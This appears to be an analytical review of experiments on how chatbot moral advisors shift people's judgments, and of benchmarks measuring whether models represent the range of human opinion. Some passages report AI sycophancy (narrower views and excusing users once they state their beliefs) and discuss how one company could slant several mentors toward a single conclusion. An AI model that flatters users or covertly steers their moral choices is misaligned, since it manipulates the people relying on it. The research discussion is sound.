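Whichever advisor the daughter picks, the conversation may change what she thinks is right. If one chatbot can strongly and lastingly shift people's moral judgments, she has more reason to consult several, so that no single one decides the matter for her. But that influence would also give more power to whoever writes the advisors. A company that wrote a Stoic, a Confucian and a utilitarian mentor could make all three lean towards selling, and she would probably take their agreement as a sign that selling was right.

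### Two chatbots with opposite theories

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from duty and another from utilitarianism. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas once more on their own.

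The researchers scored the answers with a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone brings a larger benefit, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, a similar harm achieves much less, so both theories reject it. The method compares R, the share of harmful actions a person rejects, in the two sets:

utilitarian score = R(small benefit) − R(large benefit)

duty score = R(large benefit) ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

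Process dissociation gives each person a utilitarianism score, which measures how much the size of the benefit matters to them, and a duty score, which estimates how often they reject harm when the benefit does not guide them. Suppose Ann and Ben each reject six of the ten harms that bring a large benefit. Ann also rejects nine of the ten that bring a small one, while Ben again rejects six. If we counted only their answers to the large-benefit dilemmas, where duty and benefit conflict, they would seem equally attached to duty. Process dissociation gives Ann 0.30 for utilitarianism and 0.86 for duty. Ben gets 0 for utilitarianism, because the size of the benefit makes no difference to his answers, and 0.60 for duty.

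The table shows the average scores, rescaled so that 0 is the average across all three sessions.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Duty | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory and had no significant effect on the other score. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on duty and 0.98 on utilitarianism. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the duty group scored higher on duty than about 82% of the utilitarian group. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73 standard deviations.

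Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. However, the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so part of the result could be due to people remembering their earlier answers.

Their second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the influence extended to other questions. Some participants judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the legalisation of euthanasia. The duty-based chatbot raised people's duty scores, and people with higher duty scores were less favourable to the policies. The researchers estimate that, by raising duty scores, the chatbot lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest drop in agreement was about half a point on a seven-point scale, for a policy guaranteeing free choice on abortion.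 The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

The estimates cover only the part of the chatbot's effect on policy views that runs through duty scores, not the whole difference between people who talked to it and people who didn't. They also assume that nothing else explains why people with high duty scores dislike the policies, because the researchers could randomly assign chatbots but not duty scores. Their explanation is that thinking about duty makes people wary of doing something wrong, so they prefer to leave things as they are. Since every policy was new, the experiment can't separate a dislike of change from a dislike of these policies. Asking people about repealing existing laws would help distinguish the two.

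### How long the effect lasts

A smaller experiment also found changes after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view if someone's rating was below 5 and for a more lenient one if it was above 5. The low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and averaged 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. Ratings of how severely to punish the wrongdoer mostly did not change.

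The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle, but people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one next time anyway, so some or all of the shift may not be due to the chatbot. The comparison cases don't rule this out, because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but a chatbot that sometimes pushed people further from the middle would have been a better test.

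Two weeks is also too short to show whether a change in moral judgment lasts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for positions on British policy and contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. Twenty discussions of moral dilemmas might have a more lasting effect than one policy chat of about 14 minutes. But if moral judgments fade at a similar rate, most of the change that Lyu and colleagues found would be gone within a year. Even a temporary change in the daughter's views could have permanent results, because she may sell the farm within weeks.

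### Advice with and without reasons

Philosophers who worry about moral deference would worry less if people changed their minds because they understood an argument. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether the argument matters. In May 2023 they asked Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read brief advice for or against pushing, with or without a supporting argument. The advice came from ChatGPT, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a "moral advisor". The table gives the share of the 1,269 participants who then thought it right to push.

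| Stated source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect on people's judgments, with or without an argument. People found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but this made almost no difference to whether they followed it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma unpleasant to think about, so they welcome any advice that ends it and find reasons for their choice afterwards.

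Every participant got advice, so the experiment can't show how far each recommendation moved people from what they would have said without it. Most people in other studies oppose pushing, which suggests that the advice to push had a larger effect than the advice against it. Participants also read a transcript instead of having a conversation, and few of them can have cared about the stranger the way the daughter cares about her brother.

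Arguments seem to matter more in longer exchanges. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people's policy views moved, but inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

A Russian experiment found that reasons matter for moral questions too. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 dilemmas. Some answered during a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer. Others heard recordings in a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the supposed AI chose an option that went against common moral norms. The researchers report that the supposed AI influenced people about as much as the actors did when it gave a sentence or two of reasons, but less when it gave only its answer.

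In the group with actors, 56% of the answers people gave aloud clearly differed from the ones they wrote down privately. With the AI, at most 3% did. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI that gave reasons changed people's minds, but the figures may only show that people feel no need to pretend in front of a machine.

The paper's measure of conformity also has a more basic problem. It is based on how close people's answers were to a set of expected answers, described as coming from a control group that heard no advice. But the AI was supposed to contradict what such people normally say. If the description is accurate, answers close to the expected ones would show resistance to the advice, and the result would be reversed. The experiment by Krügel and colleagues is larger and much clearer, so it deserves more weight.

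Both results could be right. In interviews, people who had heard the AI's answers without reasons called it a "soulless machine" or said it needed more training. They had heard a dozen strange answers, while Krügel's participants read only one. An unexplained verdict may sway people once but stop swaying them when the advisor keeps giving strange answers. Either way, builders can't assume that people who see an advisor's reasons are guided by those reasons.

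### A popular advisor that did not change donations

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot running GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it with anyone.

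People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by more than 0.9 standard deviations. They also said it had changed their minds slightly more. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences between these amounts was statistically significant.

The result does not prove that the chatbot had no effect, because the published figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1 compared with no advice. The chatbot probably did not make people much more generous, but it could have made them somewhat less so.

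### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the chatbots had different instructions. Lyu and colleagues and Teng and colleagues told their chatbots which way to argue, and Krügel's participants read advice that took a clear side. The chatbot in the donation experiment was only told to stay on the topic. It affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged a plan. When the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In the conversations where it suggested a sum, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisors suggested.

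Hackenburg and colleagues provide good evidence that conversations with an AI can change what people do with their own money, not just what they say about imaginary cases. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, people gave 21 pence more than after a chat about a neutral subject, while professional fundraisers raised donations by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1, and neither the AI conversation nor the fundraiser conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. A pound is a small sum, so people might still resist when more is at stake.

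People in the donation experiment had also stated a plan before they talked to the advisor, and the plan strongly predicted their final choice. But prior commitment is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because Lyu's and Teng's participants also gave their own judgments first and still changed them.

The comparison favours the explanation based on instructions but does not prove it, because the experiments also differed in the model, the charity and the amount of money. To test that explanation, researchers would need to repeat the £97 lottery with one chatbot told to encourage giving, one told to discourage it and one given neither instruction.

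In all of these experiments, how much people liked an advisor was a poor guide to how much it influenced them. The chatbot that people trusted more than a human did not change their donations. Krügel's participants found advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but followed it no more often. Teng's participants rated the chatbot that changed their views about as convincing as one that talked about neutral subjects. Developers can't learn from satisfaction surveys whether an AI mentor influences people, so they have to measure people's judgments before and after they use it.

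The AI mentors that Volkman and Gabriels propose would each argue for a tradition, so they resemble Lyu's chatbots more than the agreeable chatbot in the lottery. One such mentor, used alone, could well strongly influence the daughter's judgment. A map of options doesn't favor a particular position and might influence her less, unless it goes along with whatever she already plans to do.

### More perspectives, similar conclusions

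AI can also affect how many considerations people take into account, even when their conclusion stays the same. In the pilot study *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, Choi (2026) asked 29 people what a company should do about a product defect it had not fully disclosed. One group had to consult a chatbot, another could if they wished, and a third was not allowed to.

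Three coders, who did not know which group each person was in, counted the distinct perspectives in each answer, such as a legal, technical or employee's view. People who had to use AI averaged 2.30 perspectives, compared with 0.87 in each of the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly in how many different arguments people considered against their own position. Most people in every group favoured telling customers.

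Each group had only nine or ten people, so a few long lists could have produced much of the gap. Choi recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so those who signed up for a task that required AI may have differed from the others from the start. Choi also chose a case on which most people would agree, so the study had little chance of finding a change in conclusions. Participants could also have copied "regulators" and "shareholders" from a chatbot's list without thinking about either. The pilot gives a reason to run a larger study but provides little evidence on whether several perspectives improve moral judgment.

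### One voice or several

No experiment seems to compare one moral advisor with several that disagree. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* showed every participant three advisors, so it had no group with only one. The closest comparisons involve factual questions rather than moral ones.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge statements about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. In some sessions two AI advisors argued opposite sides, and in others a single advisor argued for a side chosen at random. People's accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with two advisors and stayed at about 60% with one. When a single advisor argued against a person's correct answer, the person gave it up about half the time. People also switched answers less often when they heard both sides, though this difference was statistically clear only among people who started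 with mainstream views about the disease.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found much the same for little-known scientific topics. Two opposing advisors raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single advisor made no significant difference.

A second advisor therefore seems to protect people from a single misleading one when the question has a correct answer. The farm case may have no correct answer. The two mentors' arguments might then cancel out and leave the daughter's view unchanged, or she might follow the more fluent mentor.

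In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five chatbots that all took the same side. The arguments were the same regardless of the number of chatbots. People moved further towards the chatbots' view, and felt more pressure to agree, when several chatbots presented it than when one did. Five chatbots were no more effective than three, and drove more people away from the chatbots' view.

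In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisors on predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. People relied too heavily on the advisors when they all agreed, and relied on them less when one disagreed. When opinions were widely split, people became confused. Small panels led to more accurate predictions than a single advisor, but larger ones brought no further gain.

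To test this with moral advice, researchers could extend the experiment by Lyu and colleagues. Some participants would talk to the duty-based chatbot, some to the utilitarian one, some to both and some to neither. Another group would see a map that describes both theories without arguing for either. Every group that receives advice should get the same total amount of text, since longer messages with more claims are more persuasive. The follow-up should take place months later and use new dilemmas, so that participants can't repeat answers they remember.

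Process dissociation would be especially useful for people who talk to both chatbots. If the chatbots' effects cancel out, neither score should change, but if people come to take both theories more seriously, both scores should rise. A single scale from duty to utilitarianism would show no change in either case, although supporters of using several mentors hope only for the second.

To test how much influence the mentors' writer has, another group would talk to three mentors with different names and traditions, all written to favour the same conclusion. The researchers would compare this group with people who got the same arguments from one chatbot. If the three mentors change people's views more, as Song and colleagues found with social issues, then a set of mentors from a single company could influence the daughter more than one openly opinionated advisor would.

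## Measuring whether the perspectives match what people think

A company that slanted all its mentors towards selling would also mislead the daughter about what other people think. Researchers can check for this by asking many people the same questions and comparing their answers with a model's. They use at least three measures, which can give very different impressions of the same answer.

### Coverage, distance and entropy

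Coverage is the share of people's views that an answer represents. If some people would sell the farm, some would keep it and some would lease part of it, an answer that leaves out the second view has a coverage of 2/3.

Distance measures the difference between how often people and a model give each answer. If 55% of people call an act acceptable, and a model asked repeatedly calls it acceptable 95% of the time, the distance is |0.55 − 0.95| = 0.40. A small distance means good distributional alignment.

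Entropy measures how evenly people or models spread their reasons over different values:

entropy = −(sum over values of share × log share) ÷ log(number of values)

Normalized entropy is 0 if the same value appears in every reason and no others do, and 1 if all values come up equally often. Suppose people discussing the farm cite loyalty, care, honesty and autonomy 25% of the time each. The entropy of their reasons is 1. If autonomy makes up 70% of the values in a model's reasons and the others make up 10% each, the entropy is 0.68.

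An answer can cover every view and still misstate how common each one is, for instance by giving equal space to a view held by 5% of people and one held by 70%. Entropy doesn't depend on which values come up, so a model that cited loyalty 70% of the time would also score 0.68.

Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model's answers may vary because the model is uncertain rather than because people disagree, so varied answers do not prove pluralism. They also show that a perfect match with a whole population can hide large errors about groups within it. Suppose 80% of older people and 20% of younger people would keep the farm, and the two groups are equally large. A model that reverses the two figures still correctly predicts that half of all people would keep it. Checking smaller groups exposes such errors, but a survey may include too few people from each group to give a reliable figure.

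### OvertonBench

The OvertonBench test, which Fu, Son and Bogunovic adapted for their small models, measures coverage by whether people say they feel represented. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 1,208 people in the United States each answer three of 60 questions. Fifteen questions were about political disputes such as gun control, and 45 were about values, work, religion, family and similar subjects. The participants matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party.

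For each question, participants wrote their own view. They then read replies from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply represented their perspective. Finally, they voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers used the votes to sort people into opinion groups, with a method adapted from Polis, a tool for large public consultations. It puts people who vote alike together, creates new groups for people who fit nowhere and merges groups that are very similar, so the number of groups differs between questions. A reply covers a group's view if the group's average rating is at least 4. The score for a model is then

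OvertonScore = average over questions of (groups covered ÷ all groups)

The eight models scored 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. DeepSeek V3 did best and Gemma 3-27B worst, but only Gemma differed significantly from the average. Even when the researchers counted a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it, the score rose only to 0.69.

A second version of the score weights each group by its size. The two versions can differ greatly, as these results for single questions show.

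| Question | Groups | Model | Coverage | Coverage weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia as an ally | 8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Russia as an ally | 8 | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Gay conversion therapy | 13 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Gun control | 6 | o4-mini | 0.33 | 0.66 |

On the Russia question, Claude and Llama each represented four of the eight groups, but Claude's four contained only 7% of participants, or about four of the roughly 60 people who answered. Some groups must therefore have had a single member. The low scores are less alarming than they look because the unweighted score counts that one person's view as much as a view shared by 30 people.

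The weighted scores are more worrying. They averaged 0.48, while a reply that represented only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52. Seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, so they often failed to represent even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this is partly because people in a large group may disagree about whether a reply represents them.

No model was the most pluralistic on every subject. OpenAI's o4-mini ranked first on the political questions but second to last on the others, or last when groups were weighted by size. DeepSeek V3 ranked last on the political questions and first on the rest. Someone building an advisor for family dilemmas should therefore test it on those.

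Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with an earlier study of political slant. Models that represented more views tended to look more slanted to readers (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). With only seven models, this could easily be chance. But it is plausible, because a bland centrist reply can avoid offending people without representing their views.

A perfect score of 1 may also be too high a standard. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured how much of the variety in one sample of human writing a second human sample of the same size covered. In three creative tasks, such as writing Harry Potter fan fiction, the second sample covered about 89%, compared with 35% to 47% on average for five small open models. OvertonBench has no such human comparison, so nobody knows whether a thoughtful person trying to represent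 everyone's views on gun control would score 0.9 or 0.5.

### The automated judge and newer models

Collecting human ratings for every new model is slow, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated judge. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict a participant's rating of a new reply from what she wrote and how she rated the other models' replies. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for averaging the participant's other ratings, so the judge added little accuracy.

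The researchers report that rankings based on the judge correlate at 0.88 with rankings based on people. But they replaced human ratings with the judge's for only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each ranking were still human. Comparing all eight of the judge's published scores with the human scores gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

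*PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test based on Reddit discussions and structured debates from the website Kialo, gives another reason for caution about automated judges. Models tended to overestimate the number of viewpoints and to misread passages in which a writer concedes a point to the other side. A judge with these weaknesses could credit an advisor with more perspectives than its reply contains.

Some newer models have OvertonBench scores only from the judge. On the political questions, it gave Grok-4 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini. Fu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to give several perspectives before they tested it, so their result is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would get. There seem to be no published scores for models released in late 2026. These results don't suggest that newer models automatically represent more views, but a few scores from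 an unreliable judge can't rule it out.

### Verdicts on real dilemmas

OvertonBench evaluates single replies, while *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares how often people and models condemn the same conduct. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One man, for example, refused to pay for his brother's graduate school. He could afford it but had two children of his own.

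The researchers began with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each one without the forum's distinctive language, partly because models tend to favor the narrator and partly because the original posts may have been in their training data. GPT-4o-mini then checked each rewrite three times for resemblance to a post from the forum. The researchers kept only the 7.2% that passed as unlike a forum post in all three checks, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 each.

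Ten models, from families including GPT, Claude and Llama, then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. Of these families, GPT came closest to people's judgments, with an average distance of about 0.25. A panel that drew its answers from all the models was closer still, at 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender did not help.

Models matched people's judgments well when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but less closely as agreement fell. In the most divided cases, the distance from people's judgments was 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.30 for the panel, because even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

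Two simple rules put these figures in perspective. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly between 50% and 100% agreement, according to Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper. It follows roughly that

| Method | Distance when 50–60% agree | Average over all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for every verdict | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Always side with the majority | 0.45 | 0.25 |
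| GPT models | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Panel of models | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Flipping a coin would therefore do about as well as a GPT model on average, and far better on low-consensus dilemmas. But a coin would not be a good advisor, because it would condemn obviously innocent people half the time, which the average conceals. An advisor that always found the majority view would not be a failure, even though its average distance would be no better. A model's distance improves if it varies its answers when people disagree, even if the variation has nothing to do with why they disagree. In the earlier version of the paper, every model scored worse at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers, which supports this reading.

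Russo and colleagues used Kaleido, the value-listing software, to find the values in people's and models' explanations, and grouped them into 60 kinds. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models' values were also less varied within a single dilemma, with an average entropy of 0.46 compared with 0.57 for people. This gap was widest where people disagreed most.

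Part of this difference may arise because Kaleido learned from values that GPT-4 had listed, so it may recognise a chatbot's abstract moral language more reliably than a sarcastic Reddit comment. Still, a daughter who read about her autonomy in every chatbot reply might learn less than she would from 32 strangers, one of whom would probably mention her brother's children or the neighbours.

### Giving the model people's values

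To narrow the gap, Russo and colleagues developed Dynamic Moral Profiling. The method first counts how often people cite each of the 60 values in dilemmas on a given topic, such as family. It then draws a few values at random, favoring those cited more often, and gives each a weight to form a profile. The model judges the dilemma using this profile. For the farm, one profile might emphasize loyalty and honesty, and the next care and well-being. The researchers repeat the process until they have as many model judgments as human ones.

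The average distance fell from 0.22 with the panel to 0.08 with the profiles, a 64.3% improvement based on the unrounded distances. In the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. Flipping a coin would do as well there but not across the whole collection, so the profiles must add more than randomness. The top ten values' share also fell, from 81.6% to 51.3%, which is unsurprising because the instructions specify which values the model should use.

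The first test used the same dilemmas the researchers had taken the values from. On 300 new dilemmas from the same forum, the distance fell from 0.24 to 0.11, a 54.2% improvement, which is smaller than in the first test but still large. Profiles based on six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, did not help, which suggests that a short list of values is too coarse.

Because a real user reads one reply rather than 32, Russo and colleagues made a version that combines several profiles in a single explanation, and asked 100 people to compare it with an ordinary one. People found the combined version noticeably more pluralistic and about as clear and useful, but preferred it only 51.6% of the time. So matching the spread of opinion much more closely made little difference to how much people liked the advice. The study did not test whether the combined version helped people decide.

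### What the Reddit sample can represent

The forum has more than 22 million members, and its dilemmas are real, detailed and close to what people ask chatbots. But its members are mostly English speakers who enjoy discussing private conflicts in public, and Russo and colleagues warn that the members' judgments probably reflect Western, Anglo-American norms. A low distance between a model's judgments and theirs would not show that the model matches the opinions of Catholics in Manila or of the daughter's relatives.

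Commenters also choose which posts to answer, and they can usually read earlier replies first. Posts about in-laws or weddings may attract people with strong feelings about those subjects, and some of the agreement among commenters may come from reading each other's replies. All of them read only the narrator's side. The filtering adds another distortion, because the 7.2% of posts that no longer resembled the forum may differ from the rest.

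The forum also differs from the daughter's case because commenters mostly assign blame for something that has happened, while she wants to know what to do. People could agree that she would do nothing wrong by selling and still disagree about whether she should sell.

### When the user reveals what she thinks

The range of views a model gives can also depend on how the user asks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, which measures coverage without asking people to rate replies. It breaks people's answers in real online discussions into separate claims, removes the overlap, and checks how many of the claims appear in a model's reply. This is more detailed than sorting people into groups, since a person in one group may make three claims and a reply may include only one of them.

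The researchers found that models covered a narrower range of views when users revealed their own beliefs, which they attribute to sycophancy. The daughter might get a full range of views if she asks "What should I do about the farm?" and a narrower one if she writes "I think I should sell." A test that uses only neutral questions, as OvertonBench does, would not detect this narrowing. People who bring a real problem to a chatbot often mention what they are inclined to do.

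Training can reduce the related tendency to take the user's side. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a training method called PlurPO on dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. Of the models compared, the PlurPO model was the least likely to excuse users whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Another test presented each conflict twice, once from each side. The PlurPO model was again the least likely to tell both narrators that they had done nothing wrong. It made the equally serious error of telling both that they were wrong at a similar rate. This second test doesn't depend on majority opinion, only on the two stories describing the same conflict.

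### Models that seldom hesitate

People sometimes can't decide, and a comparison of verdicts misses this if it forces everyone to choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' answers about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The patients differed in traits such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The human answers came from earlier experiments. The nine models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which now have successors.

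Models agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect, but often disagreed with the majority in cases designed to be controversial. Some models based their choice on a single trait. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while people usually did but made exceptions, such as when the younger patient was a heavy drinker with a serious illness. Across 14 pairs of patients, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, compared with between 0.2% and 6% in the models' repeated answers.

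That last comparison is between many people and one model, and a single person asked 60 times would probably also give much the same answer each time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that one model may advise many people, so its consistency matters in a way that one person's does not. If every family with a dilemma like the farm case consulted the same model, they might all get the same advice, whereas different people would have given them different advice.

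The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, but models rarely did, even when the researchers replaced it with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Hosseini told Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, that people often express indecision "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency". If so, some human indecision isn't worth copying, but a model that rarely expresses indecision doesn't show users which questions are hard.

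Dickerson and colleagues next trained four small open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. After training, the best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77% of people's later choices, up from 58%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well. With the coin available, the models also began to express indecision, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers concerned choices that the person had made firmly. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had hesitated. Some of these misses were unavoidable, because two people who see the same patients may not both hesitate. Even so, an advisor that calls the wrong choices hard could be as misleading as one that never calls a choice hard.

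### When rewording breaks the match

A model can match people's judgments on familiar cases without responding to the details that people respond to. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in 30 of these scenarios to alter their meaning. They collected ratings from 374 Americans and four models, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

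| Original and reworded scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.9 / 0.5 | −3.9 / −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 / −1.4 | 3.9 / 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.8 / 1.2 | −4.0 / −1.6 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the new wording. People changed their ratings by 2.2 points on average, while GPT-4o-mini changed its by only 0.4. Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments, did no better than the general-purpose model it was based on.

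Some of the changes are odd enough to make the human ratings hard to interpret. One scenario involves an elderly mosquito that misses a lift, and another involves a man who stops his wife from meeting aliens. The four models are also old, and a current one would very probably distinguish "shaming" from "shaving". The experiment is therefore more useful for learning how to test an advisor than for judging how good today's advisors are.

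Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues tested newer models with irrelevant distractions, but a good test should also change details that matter. In the farm case, a tester could replace "he made her promise never to sell" with "he made her promise never to sell to a developer". People would presumably accept a sale to a neighbour much more readily, and if an advisor matched them on the first version, its answers should shift in the same direction.

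### Whether opinion is the right target

All these measures treat human opinion as the standard. The best argument for this is legitimacy. Users did not choose the values of the company that trained their chatbot, and on a question like the one about the farm, the company has no special authority to decide which reasonable view is best. If the model's answers reflect what people think, the company has less power to spread its own outlook, or one that training produced by accident. Dickerson and colleagues add that a single definite answer hides reasonable disagreement, which makes it harder for the people affected to challenge a decision.

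Common views can be wrong, as most white Southerners' views on slavery were, and an advisor that matched them perfectly would reproduce the errors. High coverage is not always good either. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented only two of the 13 groups, but these contained 82% of participants. Whether it should have done more for the other 11 depends on what they believed and whether their reasons were defensible, which the score doesn't measure. People may also feel unrepresented by a reply just because it corrects their factual mistake.

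Defenders of opinion measures can answer that an advisor can report what people think without endorsing it. It could tell the daughter, "In a survey, most people said they would lease the farm. The main reason others gave for keeping it was the promise." These are factual claims, so they should be judged on accuracy, which doesn't require assuming that the majority is right. The approach also suits what models can do. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nicole Meister and others, which found that models are generally more accurate when they state a population's opinions directly than when they reproduce them through repeated answers.

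That reply weakens the case for making a model's own verdicts match the public's. If an advisor can report that 55% of people find an act acceptable, it doesn't need to call the act acceptable in 55% of its conversations. The legitimacy argument still supports measuring coverage, because an advisor that omits a widely held view can't report it accurately. It also supports checking whether the advisor omits one group's views more often than another's.

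Reporting opinion is not neutral, however. People often move towards a majority view when they hear about one, so the daughter might lease the farm because most strangers would. Someone also has to choose which people to ask, and the Americans in OvertonBench and the commenters on Reddit won't have to explain a sale to her uncle. The opinions that matter most to her decision may be those of her brother and a few relatives, which no survey contains, so the advisor should suggest that she ask them.
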